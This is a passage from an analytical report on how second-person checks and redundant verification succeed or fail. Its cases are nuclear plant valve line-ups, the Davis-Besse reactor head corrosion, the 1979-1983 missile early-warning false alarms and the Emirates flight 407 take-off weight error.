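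### What was still going wrong in 1984

By June 1984 the NRC considered that staff errors were still disabling safety systems "at an excessive rate". In a notice to the plants, it blamed weak verification programmes. Inspectors had found problems with how plants defined "independent verification" and "qualified personnel", which activities the programmes covered, and whether checkers used the working procedure. Some procedures did not make clear exactly what a person had to complete before signing. Managers also differed in how much importance they gave the checks.

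The notice lists errors at six plants that led to tougher enforcement action. The last column of the table shows where the checking fell short in each case.

| Plant | What was wrong | For how long | Where the checking fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden 2 | Open valves on a sight glass breached the containment | About a month in 1982 | Nothing revealed the open valves until operating staff found them |
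| Indian Point 2 | A tank of boron solution for emergency injection lacked its required pressure | Periods on 12 days in 1982 | Staff did not respond properly to a low-pressure alarm or spot abnormal trends in their own logs |
| Oyster Creek | Workers had assembled a containment valve incorrectly | More than 21 months | The periodic functional test could not reveal the fault |
| Rancho Seco | A diesel generator and, later, an injection pump were out of service without the control room knowing | 29 hours and 66 hours | Operators filled in the log sheet without making sure it was accurate |
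| Arkansas Nuclear One 2 | Battery readings were outside their limits in three quarterly tests running | About nine months | The procedure gave the limits but did not identify them as pass-or-fail values |
| Turkey Point | Closed steam valves disabled two auxiliary feedwater pumps | Five days | An operator tagged the wrong valves and no check revealed it |

Turkey Point came closest to repeating Three Mile Island. Its three auxiliary feedwater pumps served two reactors, one of which was running at full power. One pump was already out of service for maintenance. On 14 April 1983 an operator went to confirm that valves on newly installed steam lines were shut and to tag them. The operator instead tagged the older lines that supplied the other two pumps, and the valves there were closed. The running reactor therefore had no working auxiliary feedwater pump for five days, until the same operator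 happened to realise the mistake and reported it.

The NRC argued that adequate independent verification could have prevented many of the events behind its enforcement actions since 1979. This is convincing for Turkey Point, where a second person with the right valve numbers would probably have noticed that the tags were misplaced. It is less convincing for Arkansas, because a second tester following the same vague procedure would have had no better reason to reject the battery. A second signature would have done little at Oyster Creek, which needed a better test, or at Indian Point, where somebody needed to respond to an alarm.

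Some in the industry objected that independent verification took too long and showed a lack of confidence in operators. The NRC called this view shortsighted because even the best operators sometimes make mistakes. However, it only suggested that plants review the notice and did not require them to reply.

### Checking a line-up, and setting a throttle valve

A line-up is the set of positions that a system's valves and switches must be in for it to work. Under the NRC's rule, the first operator sets each valve to the position required on a list and initials its line. A second qualified operator then takes the procedure to each valve, identifies the valve by its label, checks its actual position and initials separately. If a valve is in the wrong position, the second operator reports it before anyone declares the system ready.

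The second operator does not always have to walk to the valve, because the NRC accepted a control-room instrument for one of the two verifications if it gave a positive indication and somebody observed it directly and recorded it. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island would not have worked for this because it showed the command, not the valve's position. The lights for the feedwater valves did show their position, but a checker would have had to lift the tag to see one of them.

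The NRC also warned about replacing the second operator with a functional test. A plant can test a pump by recirculating water through a short loop, and the pump will pass even if a valve on the line to the steam generators is shut. The test has to cover every part of the system that the earlier work affected.

Independent verification suits valves that should be fully open or fully shut, because the second operator can confirm the position afterwards without disturbing it. A throttle valve is harder to verify because it stays partly open to limit the flow, and the procedure may specify its setting as a number of turns from shut. On many throttle valves, an operator cannot tell three and a half turns from four by looking. The second operator would have to close the valve and count the turns while reopening it, which interrupts the flow and replaces the original setting with a new, unverified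 one.

For this reason, throttle valves need concurrent verification, in which both people are present while the first sets the valve. They agree that it is the right valve, watch it reach the shut position and count the turns as it opens. Counting silently and comparing totals at the end would preserve some of the independence they lose by working side by side. If the system has a flow meter, its reading provides evidence that does not depend on either count.

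### Fifty-one failures of every redundant component

Nuclear plants have spare pumps and lines to protect against a single misplaced valve. That protection failed at Three Mile Island because both valves were shut at once. The *ICDE Topical Report* (2025) from the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, examines 51 events of this sort, in which human error before any accident had disabled every component in a redundant group. The events come from a database that several countries use to share records of common-cause failures.

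The database held 1,709 events, and 397 of them appeared to stem from earlier human actions, maintenance or inadequate procedures. Such events made up 23% of the total but 47% (64 of 137) of those in which every component failed completely. The analysts focused on the complete failures, excluded some from countries no longer active in the project, and added a few others. They recorded how each of the resulting 51 was discovered.

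| How the failure came to light | Events |
|---|---|
| Monitoring in the control room | 13 |
| Test during operation | 10 |
| Test during the annual overhaul | 8 |
| The plant called on the equipment and it failed | 8 |
| Monitoring on a walk through the plant | 5 |
| Maintenance or other test | 1 |
| Unscheduled test | 1 |
| Unknown or no data | 5 |

Routine monitoring and tests during operation or overhaul revealed 36 of the 51 failures, or about 70%. Eight went unnoticed until the plant needed the equipment. Some of the five failures found by people walking through the plant may have been noticed by chance, because the categories do not show whether the person had a sheet listing the faulty component.

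There is also no category for verification by a second person, and an error that a second operator corrects within the hour may never enter the database. The table therefore can't be used to compare second-person checks with tests or alarms.

The summary figures overstate how much is known about how long the failures lay hidden. The analysts classed 14 events as lasting hours at most, 13 as lasting days or months, and 28 as lasting longer than several months. Those counts add up to 55, not 51, and the Nuclear Energy Agency does not explain the difference. The group of 28 includes 17 events of unknown duration, so at most 11 were known to have lasted longer than several months. All eight failures discovered when the plant needed the equipment are in this group, but the analysts put such events there by default. Errors in maintenance and testing did tend to stay hidden longer than errors in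 operation, which fits what happened at Three Mile Island if staff left the valves shut after the test.

The analysts also recorded what coupled the failures, meaning why the same thing went wrong with every component. In 18 events it was a shared procedure, usually for maintenance or testing. In 12 it was an error by the same staff, and in three it was a shared maintenance or test schedule. The analysts gave the other 18 only a general operational code, which they used when several of these factors applied, none did, or the record lacked detail.

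A faulty procedure can mislead both operators, as the wrong chart did in the radiotherapy case. The 1984 notice defined independence in terms of personnel, which helps when one operator misreads a label but not when the procedure leaves out a valve. Six of the 51 events affected more than one reactor, and the analysts named procedures as a factor in all six.

The study lists deficient procedures as the sole or main root cause of 76% of the events, which probably overstates how often the written instructions were to blame. The direct causes were almost evenly split, with 26 events attributed to human actions and 24 to inadequate procedures. The 76% comes from combining the direct cause, the coupling factor and what the plant did afterwards to prevent a repeat. Plants often respond to a mistake by rewriting the procedure, which makes the event more likely to be classed as procedural.

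Some of the events closely resemble Three Mile Island. At one plant, workers replaced the turbines that drove the auxiliary feedwater pumps, and nobody reopened the system's valves during the testing that followed. At another, staff left auxiliary feedwater valves closed after a reactor shutdown because they had not followed the guidance on confirming valve positions. Elsewhere, two teams running tests at the same time disabled both pumps of a cooling system, although either test alone would have left one pump available.

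One plant had isolated all its boron accumulators, tanks that inject water into the reactor in an emergency, at a time when they had to be available. The safety engineer correctly advised opening the valves but had no authority to order it, and they stayed closed. Like the nurses who suspected an overdose in the Dutch hospital study, the engineer detected the error but could not get it corrected.

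### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was a warning of the Three Mile Island accident 18 months before it happened. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open there too, and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection of water. The reactor was at only 9% power, and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but according to the President's Commission, neither told other plants what the operators should have done.

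A later case at the same plant does not fit neatly into either kind of verification. In 2001 the NRC asked plants with pressurised-water reactors about cracking in the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's head, or lid. Davis-Besse shut down in February 2002 to refuel and inspect its nozzles, and ultrasonic testing found cracks in several. While workers were repairing one nozzle, it moved unexpectedly. They investigated and found a large cavity beside it. Boric acid in leaking reactor coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure.

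The nozzle inspection was a structural check for cracks, with an assigned team, a trigger and a criterion. It was not designed to find missing steel, and workers found the cavity because a nozzle shifted during the repair. By the strict definition this was a chance catch, but it took less luck than an electrician noticing a shut valve in passing. The coolant had leaked through a cracked nozzle, so the search for cracks covered the places where acid was most likely to have corroded the steel.

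The plant also had a programme for finding this kind of damage. Staff were supposed to clean boric acid deposits off the head and examine the metal underneath, but during earlier shutdowns they had seen deposits and left some in place. Counting the cavity as a success for the crack inspection makes it easy to overlook that the check designed to find corrosion had failed for years. A risk analyst could reasonably credit the inspection with finding cracks and count the corrosion programme as a miss. The discovery of this cavity is poor evidence that the next crack inspection would find another cavity.

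### When the second check becomes a habit

At the British nuclear operator that Watson and Sides reviewed, two-person checks had declined into a superficial routine, which also damaged operators' attitudes to other safety-critical checks, particularly independent verification. Staff disagreed about what the main terms meant, and the procedures and training documents were inconsistent. NRC inspectors had found much the same faults in American plants more than 30 years earlier.

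The paper doesn't make clear how often the checks failed. In one place it links a large proportion of human failures at the plant to checking, and in another it describes a large proportion of the checking activities as prone to routine failure. These are different claims, and the paper gives no number for either. Its account of how the checks deteriorated is more useful than any conclusion about how often they failed.

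Watson and Sides suggest that managers tend to regard checking as simple, so they blame a missed error on the checker's competence or the plant's culture when the real problem may be the design of the task. Organisations also add checks hastily after an accident, without asking how the new check could fail or how it will affect the rest of the work. The Nuclear Energy Agency's data point to a similar preference for administrative fixes. In 48 of the 51 events, the recorded response was a change to administrative controls, working practices or testing and maintenance policies. None of the recorded responses changed the design of the equipment.

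The remedy that Watson and Sides propose has four parts:

1. **Definitions.** The organisation agrees on what each type of check means and uses the terms consistently in its safety documents, procedures and training.
2. **Need.** Analysts identify the errors that matter most and ask whether equipment could prevent them before assigning a person to check. An indicator that shows when a fuse is missing, for instance, may be better than another signature on the maintenance form.
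3. **Practice.** Checkers learn which failure they are guarding against and what it could lead to. They have a short checklist without low-risk items, a place to work without distractions and, where independence matters, a different source of information from the first person's.
4. **Reliability.** The organisation compares how well the check performs with what its safety case assumes, and finds out why if the check falls short.

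Dropping low-risk items addresses one cause of superficial checks. An operator who has to sign for 60 items, most of them trivial, has less time and attention for the two that could disable a cooling system. Somebody might remove an item that later turns out to matter, so the second part has to come before the third.

The proposal is a reasonable response to the faults Watson and Sides found, but they are consultants describing their own framework, and they give no before-and-after figures to show that it made checkers miss fewer errors. They do suggest an easy first step for managers, which is to consider whether five workers chosen at random would give the same account of what an independent check is, how to do one, and what could happen if it failed.

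## Missile early warning: the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Between 1979 and 1983, US and Soviet warning computers falsely reported nuclear attacks. Staff at a missile warning centre can't inspect a reported attack in person the way an operator can inspect a valve, so they check one instrument's report against another's, with only minutes to do it. People rejected each false report in time, though not always by following a procedure.

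### What the US system reported, and to whom

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the US system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites and radars looked for missiles, computers processed the data, and officers at four command posts judged what it meant. NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, ran the main warning computers. The other three posts were the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, whose bomber crews stood ready to take off; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland.

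The satellites and the Pave Paws coastal radars sent their data directly to all four posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. If submarines launched missiles, an officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD.

The main safeguard was to check a warning against a sensor that worked on a different physical principle. A satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket motor, while a radar detects a solid object in flight. Something hot on the ground may register as a launch on a satellite, and a spent rocket falling out of orbit may register as a warhead on radar, but very little would cause both errors at once. A second sensor of the same kind is a weaker check because it is more likely to make the same error as the first.

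This check takes time, because the long-range radars would detect a land-based missile several minutes after the satellites did. Such a missile needs about 30 minutes to reach its target, and one launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner. In a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

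When a sensor picked up something ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. They held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and could lead to protective steps, such as launching an airborne command post. There were four of these in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

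Officers did not always escalate when the rules said they should. On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979), military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, described listening to the call and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Odom wrote that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call. The officer did not do so because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

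### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack for testing NORAD's computers fed its data into the live warning display. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The same false attack appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

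Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air force chief of staff that investigators had failed to reproduce the fault in four months. Hartinger could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The fullest official account of the response is a memo from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter, which Odom passed to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the alert procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensors did not match the display. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles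 on NORAD's display. The threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

A simulation meant to test the system should look like a plausible attack, so the display probably showed little sign that the attack wasn't real. The direct lines from the sensors revealed the error because they bypassed the computer that was producing it.

Accounts of this alarm differ on how long it lasted and whether US nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, not six, before NORAD declared that no attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown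 wrote his memo within two weeks of the event, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

Brown also wrote that the fault could not recur, because nobody would connect the test computer to the main system again without warning everyone concerned. But test data entered the system as real on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the second occasion, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised the error at once, because new precautions had given them 72 hours' notice of the test and an open telephone line between the posts.

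### June 1980: a failed chip

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to confirm that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a faulty chip costing less than 50 cents began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The chip was in the device that prepared outgoing messages, which came after the computer that analysed the sensor data. NORAD's own screens therefore showed no attack, and its staff could not see what they were sending.

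The fault first appeared on 28 May, when the display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the one at the Maryland post showed 9,000. NORAD began to investigate, but nobody called a conference. The fault returned on 3 June and lasted longer. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), a research site run by the arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig, reconstructed the sequence from declassified records, which disagree on some details.

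| Time (Eastern) | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 02:27 | | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28–02:29 | SAC's display clears | NORAD gives the all-clear; crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
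| 02:39–02:40 | | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference; NORAD judges the data false |
| 02:49 | | The Pentagon raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 02:57–02:58 | | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The last two clues existed only because the chip failed at random. If it had sent every post the same steadily growing count, only the sensor data would have contradicted the false count.

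In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the false indication within two or three minutes. But the alert lasted 33 minutes, and the Pacific Command's plane took off 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. Hart and Goldwater say the threat assessment conference was held to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project considers this explanation far too generous and sees no good reason for either conference that night. The procedures gave the officers no quick way to act on their finding that the indication was false.

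Odom probably also made his famous telephone call to Brzezinski that night. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles, and called again with the correction a minute before Brzezinski would have telephoned the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the alarm better.

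On 5 June, Brzezinski (1980) sent the Pentagon a fact sheet saying that all testing and repair work was moving to a separate computer. The next day NORAD put its live system back into the 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault, and SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, even though NORAD was looking for this error. This time NORAD needed only three and a half minutes to report formally that there was no threat, perhaps helped by a new telephone link between the posts. SAC still took 17 minutes to end its alert.

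The chip explains most but not all of the evidence. Replacing zeros with twos cannot produce the 9,000 missiles of 28 May, or the 6 that the Pentagon's display showed on 6 June. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow, at a time of high tension over new US missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Petrov was a software engineer. According to Johnson's Russia List's *Nuclear Near Miss*, he spent most of his time refining the algorithms of Oko, the satellite warning system, and regularly worked 12-hour shifts in the bunker to keep up with it. The Soviet military had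 put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

A satellite signalled that a missile had left a US launch field, and the computer then reported four more. The usual explanation is that the satellite misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket motors. Petrov called the command centre above him and insisted the alarm was false. One semi-official Russian account dates the episode to July 1983, which may be a mistake (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2022).

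Physics Today summarises the reasons Petrov later gave. He thought the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Ground-based radar also showed nothing unusual, but it could not have detected missiles until minutes after the satellite did, so an empty radar screen in those first minutes was consistent with both a false alarm and a real attack. If Petrov called before the radar could have detected anything, he was relying on his idea of how a war would start and his knowledge of the software.

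It is less clear what Petrov's post required. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that his job was to alert his superiors. According to the NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, he declared a false alarm "despite protocol". He was disobeying if his duty was to pass on the computer's warning, but doing his job if it was to report an assessment.

The case can be read as a human assessment stage working as designed. The Soviet military had put a qualified officer in the bunker, an alarm triggered his assessment, and he had a line to the next level of command. Petrov was on duty to watch for this kind of signal, unlike the electrician who happened to notice a valve. He also may not have been the last safeguard. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the alarm or kept quiet, and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project points out that Petrov did not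 know either.

The record better supports the other reading, that the military designed the post but not the judgement that made it succeed. Oko's designers were particularly proud that computers, not people, made the assessment, which is hard to reconcile with a post meant to overrule the computer. Petrov's reasons came from his own experience, and an officer who knew less about the software might have trusted it more. Under the working test for a structural check, the post had a duty and a trigger, but no account shows that it had a criterion for rejecting an alarm.

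Petrov's five-missile rule was reasonable, but a rule that helps a warning officer reject false alarms can also lead to dismissing a real attack. A real attack could first appear as a few detections, just as SAC's false display on 3 June 1980 began with two missiles and reached 200 within seconds. The rule's success in one false alarm doesn't show how it would have handled a real launch.

Like Petrov, the Pentagon duty officer in October 1979 made the right call by not doing what the rules technically required. But that officer could wait for another radar to confirm the track, whereas Petrov had to decide with little evidence from outside the system he doubted.

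### Does redundancy make a warning system safer?

The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that backups can create danger as well as prevent it, because they make a system more complicated and its faults harder to see, and can encourage people who feel protected to take more risks. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw.

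The 1980 alarms fit this argument well. NORAD constantly sent a test message to make sure its lines would work in a war, and a fault in a cheap chip could turn that message into a false warning of an attack. Because there were several command posts, several groups of officers could start an alert, and stopping it took longer.

The 1979 alarm fits less well. NORAD was running tests on its live system because it had no separate computer for them, so more duplication would have helped. And in both years, officers used redundant lines from the sensors to recognise the error. A backup seems to help if it provides separate evidence rather than just another way to raise the alarm.

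Officials answered such worries by pointing out that people had contained every alarm. Brown told Carter that the redundant warning paths had made correct decisions possible in 1979, and told him in June 1980 that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June, because people had correctly judged the machine's errors. But the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

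These alarms were contained, but the evidence is far too weak to support "no chance". Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had correctly assessed all of them. An assessment process that failed one time in ten would still get seven in a row right almost half the time. The count may also be incomplete, because before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its own equipment. Its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year.

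Sagan argued that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A coincidence with a test was unlikely, because Brown put the number of Soviet tests at only 50 to 60 a year. If each missile flew for half an hour and the tests were evenly spread, a missile would be in the air for at most 30 hours a year, so a computer fault at a random moment would overlap with a test about once in 300 times. A crisis is a bigger concern because it can last for weeks, and officers who already expect an attack may be quicker to believe a display that shows one.

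### Changes, and promises of human control

After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility, which began limited operation in September 1980. After the June 1980 alarms, NORAD removed missile counts from the line-check message, added software to compare outgoing messages with the original data, and installed a display of what it was sending.

SAC also changed its procedure. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack, so the crews ran to their planes before anyone had verified the warning. Under the new rule, the officer would usually check NORAD's data against the sensors first. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) describes a stricter rule, under which SAC would wait either for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for direct sensor data. Checking first makes SAC less likely to alert crews on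 a false alarm, but it takes up some of the few minutes bombers would have to escape a real attack.

In 1985, after these changes, the GAO found that NORAD was still reporting false events and that its computers and those of the other commands did not process data identically. Soviet engineers later dealt with the sunlight error by comparing Oko's signals with those from a satellite in a different orbit, which gave officers some of the separate evidence that Petrov had lacked.

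Governments have since committed to human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that artificial intelligence should not decide how and when to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

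A promise that covered only the decision would not have prevented any of these alarms, since people were in control throughout and the errors were in the information they received from the computers. The 2022 wording is stronger because it also covers the information a president would act on, but it does not require that the person in the loop have separate evidence or enough time to examine it. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project notes that in June 1980 officers gave weight to random numbers even though their sensor displays showed no attack. They could at least telephone NORAD, whose staff could look at the sensor data themselves. The call might not have resolved the question if software had produced a persuasive assessment by a method that neither the officers nor NORAD's staff understood.

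## Airline take-off data: the wrong weight on Emirates flight 407

Airline pilots have more time to check a computer's figures than missile warning officers did, but they too mostly compare one number with another, because they cannot see what the aircraft weighs. On 20 March 2009, the crew of Emirates flight 407 prepared to leave Melbourne for Dubai using a weight that was 100 tonnes too low. The error went undetected through five airline checks that could have exposed it.

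### From weight to speed and thrust

A heavier aircraft needs more speed for its wings to lift it, and more thrust or more runway to reach that speed. Before each flight, the crew works out three take-off speeds. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilots can start to abandon the take-off and still stop in the space available. VR, the rotation speed, is the speed at which the pilot raises the nose. V2 is the lowest speed for a safe climb if an engine has failed.

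The crew also decides how much thrust to use. Full thrust wears the engines, so airlines use less when conditions allow. On an Airbus, the pilots enter a "flex temperature" higher than the real outside temperature, and the engine controls reduce thrust as if the air were that hot.

After the accident, investigators entered both weights into one of the aircraft's laptops. *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, gives the results.

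| | Weight the crew entered: 262.9 tonnes | Weight they intended: 362.9 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 143 knots | 149 knots |
| VR | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| V2 | 154 knots | 173 knots |
| Flex temperature | 74°C | 43°C |
| Flap setting | 1+F | 3 |
| Green dot speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

If the weight entered is too low, the pilot therefore raises the nose at a speed too slow for the aircraft to fly, and the aircraft takes longer to reach even that speed because the engines are set to too little thrust.

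Green dot speed is the aircraft's most efficient speed with its flaps and wheels up. It depends only on weight and altitude, so comparing the green dot speeds from two computers is a quick way to check whether they are using the same weight.

### The checks Emirates prescribed

The laptop was not connected to the aircraft's systems. The first officer typed in the weight, runway and weather, then copied the results onto a paper flight plan. The captain typed the same results into the aircraft's flight management computer, which already held its own take-off weight. A mistyped weight on the laptop would therefore differ from a correct one in the flight management computer.

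Emirates required the pilots to make six comparisons, in roughly this order. It intended all but the third to catch a wrong weight.

| Check | What the pilots compare | Could it expose a mistyped weight? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Captain silently reviews the laptop entries | Weight on the laptop and weight in the aircraft's computer | Yes |
| 2. Both pilots compare the weights aloud | The same two weights | Yes |
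| 3. Both pilots confirm the data entry | Speeds and flex temperature in the aircraft's computer and on the flight plan | No, because both sets came from the laptop |
| 4. Both pilots silently check the take-off data | Weight in the aircraft's computer and weight on the flight plan | Yes |
| 5. First officer reads out the weights | The same two weights, which the captain also compares with the loadsheet | Yes |
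| 6. First officer reads out the green dot speed | The aircraft computer's speed and the one the captain noted earlier | Only if the captain's came from the laptop |

The third check can catch a slip by the captain in copying the results, but not any error made before that. A French study that the ATSB cites found the same weakness more widely, with crews verifying that they had entered a value but not that the value was right.

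For the sixth check, Emirates' briefing guide let the captain take the green dot speed from a printed handbook instead of the laptop. A captain who looked it up under the correct weight would get a speed that matched the one from the aircraft's computer, and would miss the laptop's error.

### Five minutes in the cockpit

The aircraft's computer gave the weight as 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to enter 362.9, adding a tonne for last-minute changes as the airline's pilots commonly did. At 21:58, while ground engineers chatted with the crew, the first officer typed 262.9 instead, probably by hitting the 2 key beside the 3. Doing the calculation and copying out the results took 26 seconds.

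The first officer thought the flex temperature looked high and meant to check it, but got distracted and trusted the later checks to find any mistake. The temperature was the first sign of a problem that anyone noticed, 33 minutes before the aircraft ran off the runway.

The captain spent about half a minute on the first check, reading the runway details aloud and then continuing in silence. Six seconds in, somebody else in the cockpit made an unrelated remark and both pilots answered. The captain later reported being distracted during this check. The pilots did not do the second check, the spoken comparison of weights. The captain went straight on to enter the laptop's results, and the first officer was soon reading back the departure clearance over the radio.

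The speeds inevitably agreed at the third check. The captain then read out the laptop's green dot speed, 225 knots. The first officer replied "checked" but could not later recall comparing that figure with anything.

Nobody knows whether the pilots made the fourth check, because it was silent and so left no trace on the voice recorder. The check repeated a comparison they were supposed to have just made, and pilots could read its wording to mean that it applied only if the load had changed.

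The fifth check came closest to exposing the error. The first officer correctly read 361.9 from the aircraft's computer, then looked at the flight plan, which said 262.9, and read out "326.9" before changing it to 362.9. Knowing what the weight should be, the first officer took the written figure for a copying mistake and changed the 2 to a 3. The check failed because the captain had only the first officer's reading of the two weights, which agreed, and the procedure did not specifically require the captain to look at the written one.

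For the sixth check, the first officer read out a green dot speed of 265 knots. It should have been within 2 knots of the laptop's figure, but the two were 40 knots apart. The captain hesitated, then said "yes". The flight plan had no space for the laptop's figure, so the captain usually wrote it on a separate piece of paper, but may have relied on memory this time. The ATSB suggests the captain may have expected any difference to show in the last digit, which was 5 in both speeds.

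The flight's relief captain, who had a habit of checking the take-off calculation, sometimes by redoing it on the spare laptop, might have caught the error. That night the first officer was using the main laptop, and people standing in the cockpit blocked the way to the spare one. No procedure required this extra check, so nobody recorded it as missing.

The five weight checks were far from independent, since the same two people made them within about three minutes, and each believed that another check would find any mistake. If the checks had been independent and each had missed one error in ten, only one wrong weight in 100,000 would have got past all five. The two had seen the procedures catch laptop errors before, and in the captain's experience the laptop's figures were "always right". They weren't short of time, as the aircraft left the gate seven minutes early.

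The results didn't look strange to the four pilots, who flew several Airbus models. In the previous two months, their take-off weights had ranged from about 150 to 370 tonnes and their take-off speeds had varied by more than 50 knots. All four had seen figures like these on this model. The captain and first officer said the take-off figures had become "just numbers".

### What the crew noticed on the runway

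With the right settings, the aircraft would have reached V1 after 1,710 metres and lifted off after 2,540. Instead, it took 2,418 metres to reach a lower V1 and 3,652 metres to lift off.

No instrument showed the pilots their acceleration or what it should have been. All four thought the take-off felt normal for a heavy A340. Acceleration is hard to judge by feel because reduced thrust makes it vary so much between flights. On the aircraft's two previous flights, between Melbourne and Auckland, the second take-off was 8% heavier than the first, but its peak acceleration was 44% lower.

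The captain called "rotate" with 1,043 metres of runway left. The nose did not rise as expected, and the captain called again. The tail struck the runway with 265 metres to go. At about that time the captain realised "something was not right" and called for full thrust, but the levers did not reach the full-thrust position until the aircraft was 57 metres from the end. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, became airborne about three seconds after the thrust increased, and hit a light and several antennas. The crew climbed away, dumped fuel and returned to Melbourne.

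The ATSB concluded that the captain's use of full thrust very likely made the outcome less serious. The recovery was unplanned because the crew had no procedure for detecting slow acceleration. The captain partly credited it to remembering reports of an earlier take-off incident involving another Emirates A340. The captain's recollection is one piece of evidence that circulating accounts of past incidents can help.

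ATSB researchers found 31 cases of wrong take-off data between January 1989 and June 2009. A 2004 crash of this kind in Halifax, Canada, killed all seven crew of a cargo aircraft. In Auckland in 2003, the first officer of a Boeing 747 wrote down its weight as 247,400 kilograms instead of 347,400. The captain checked the loadsheet against the aircraft's computer and they agreed, but this check did not cover the weight used to calculate the take-off speeds. The captain then replaced the computer's speeds with ones based on the wrong weight, and the tail struck the runway.

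### What an observer saw on 60 ordinary flights

Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 scheduled flights at three airlines to see how crews use checks on ordinary flights. He noted every deviation from written procedure, however minor, and whether anyone corrected it. The NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight.

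| Type of deviation | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring the aircraft and each other | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Total | 899 | 161 (18%) |

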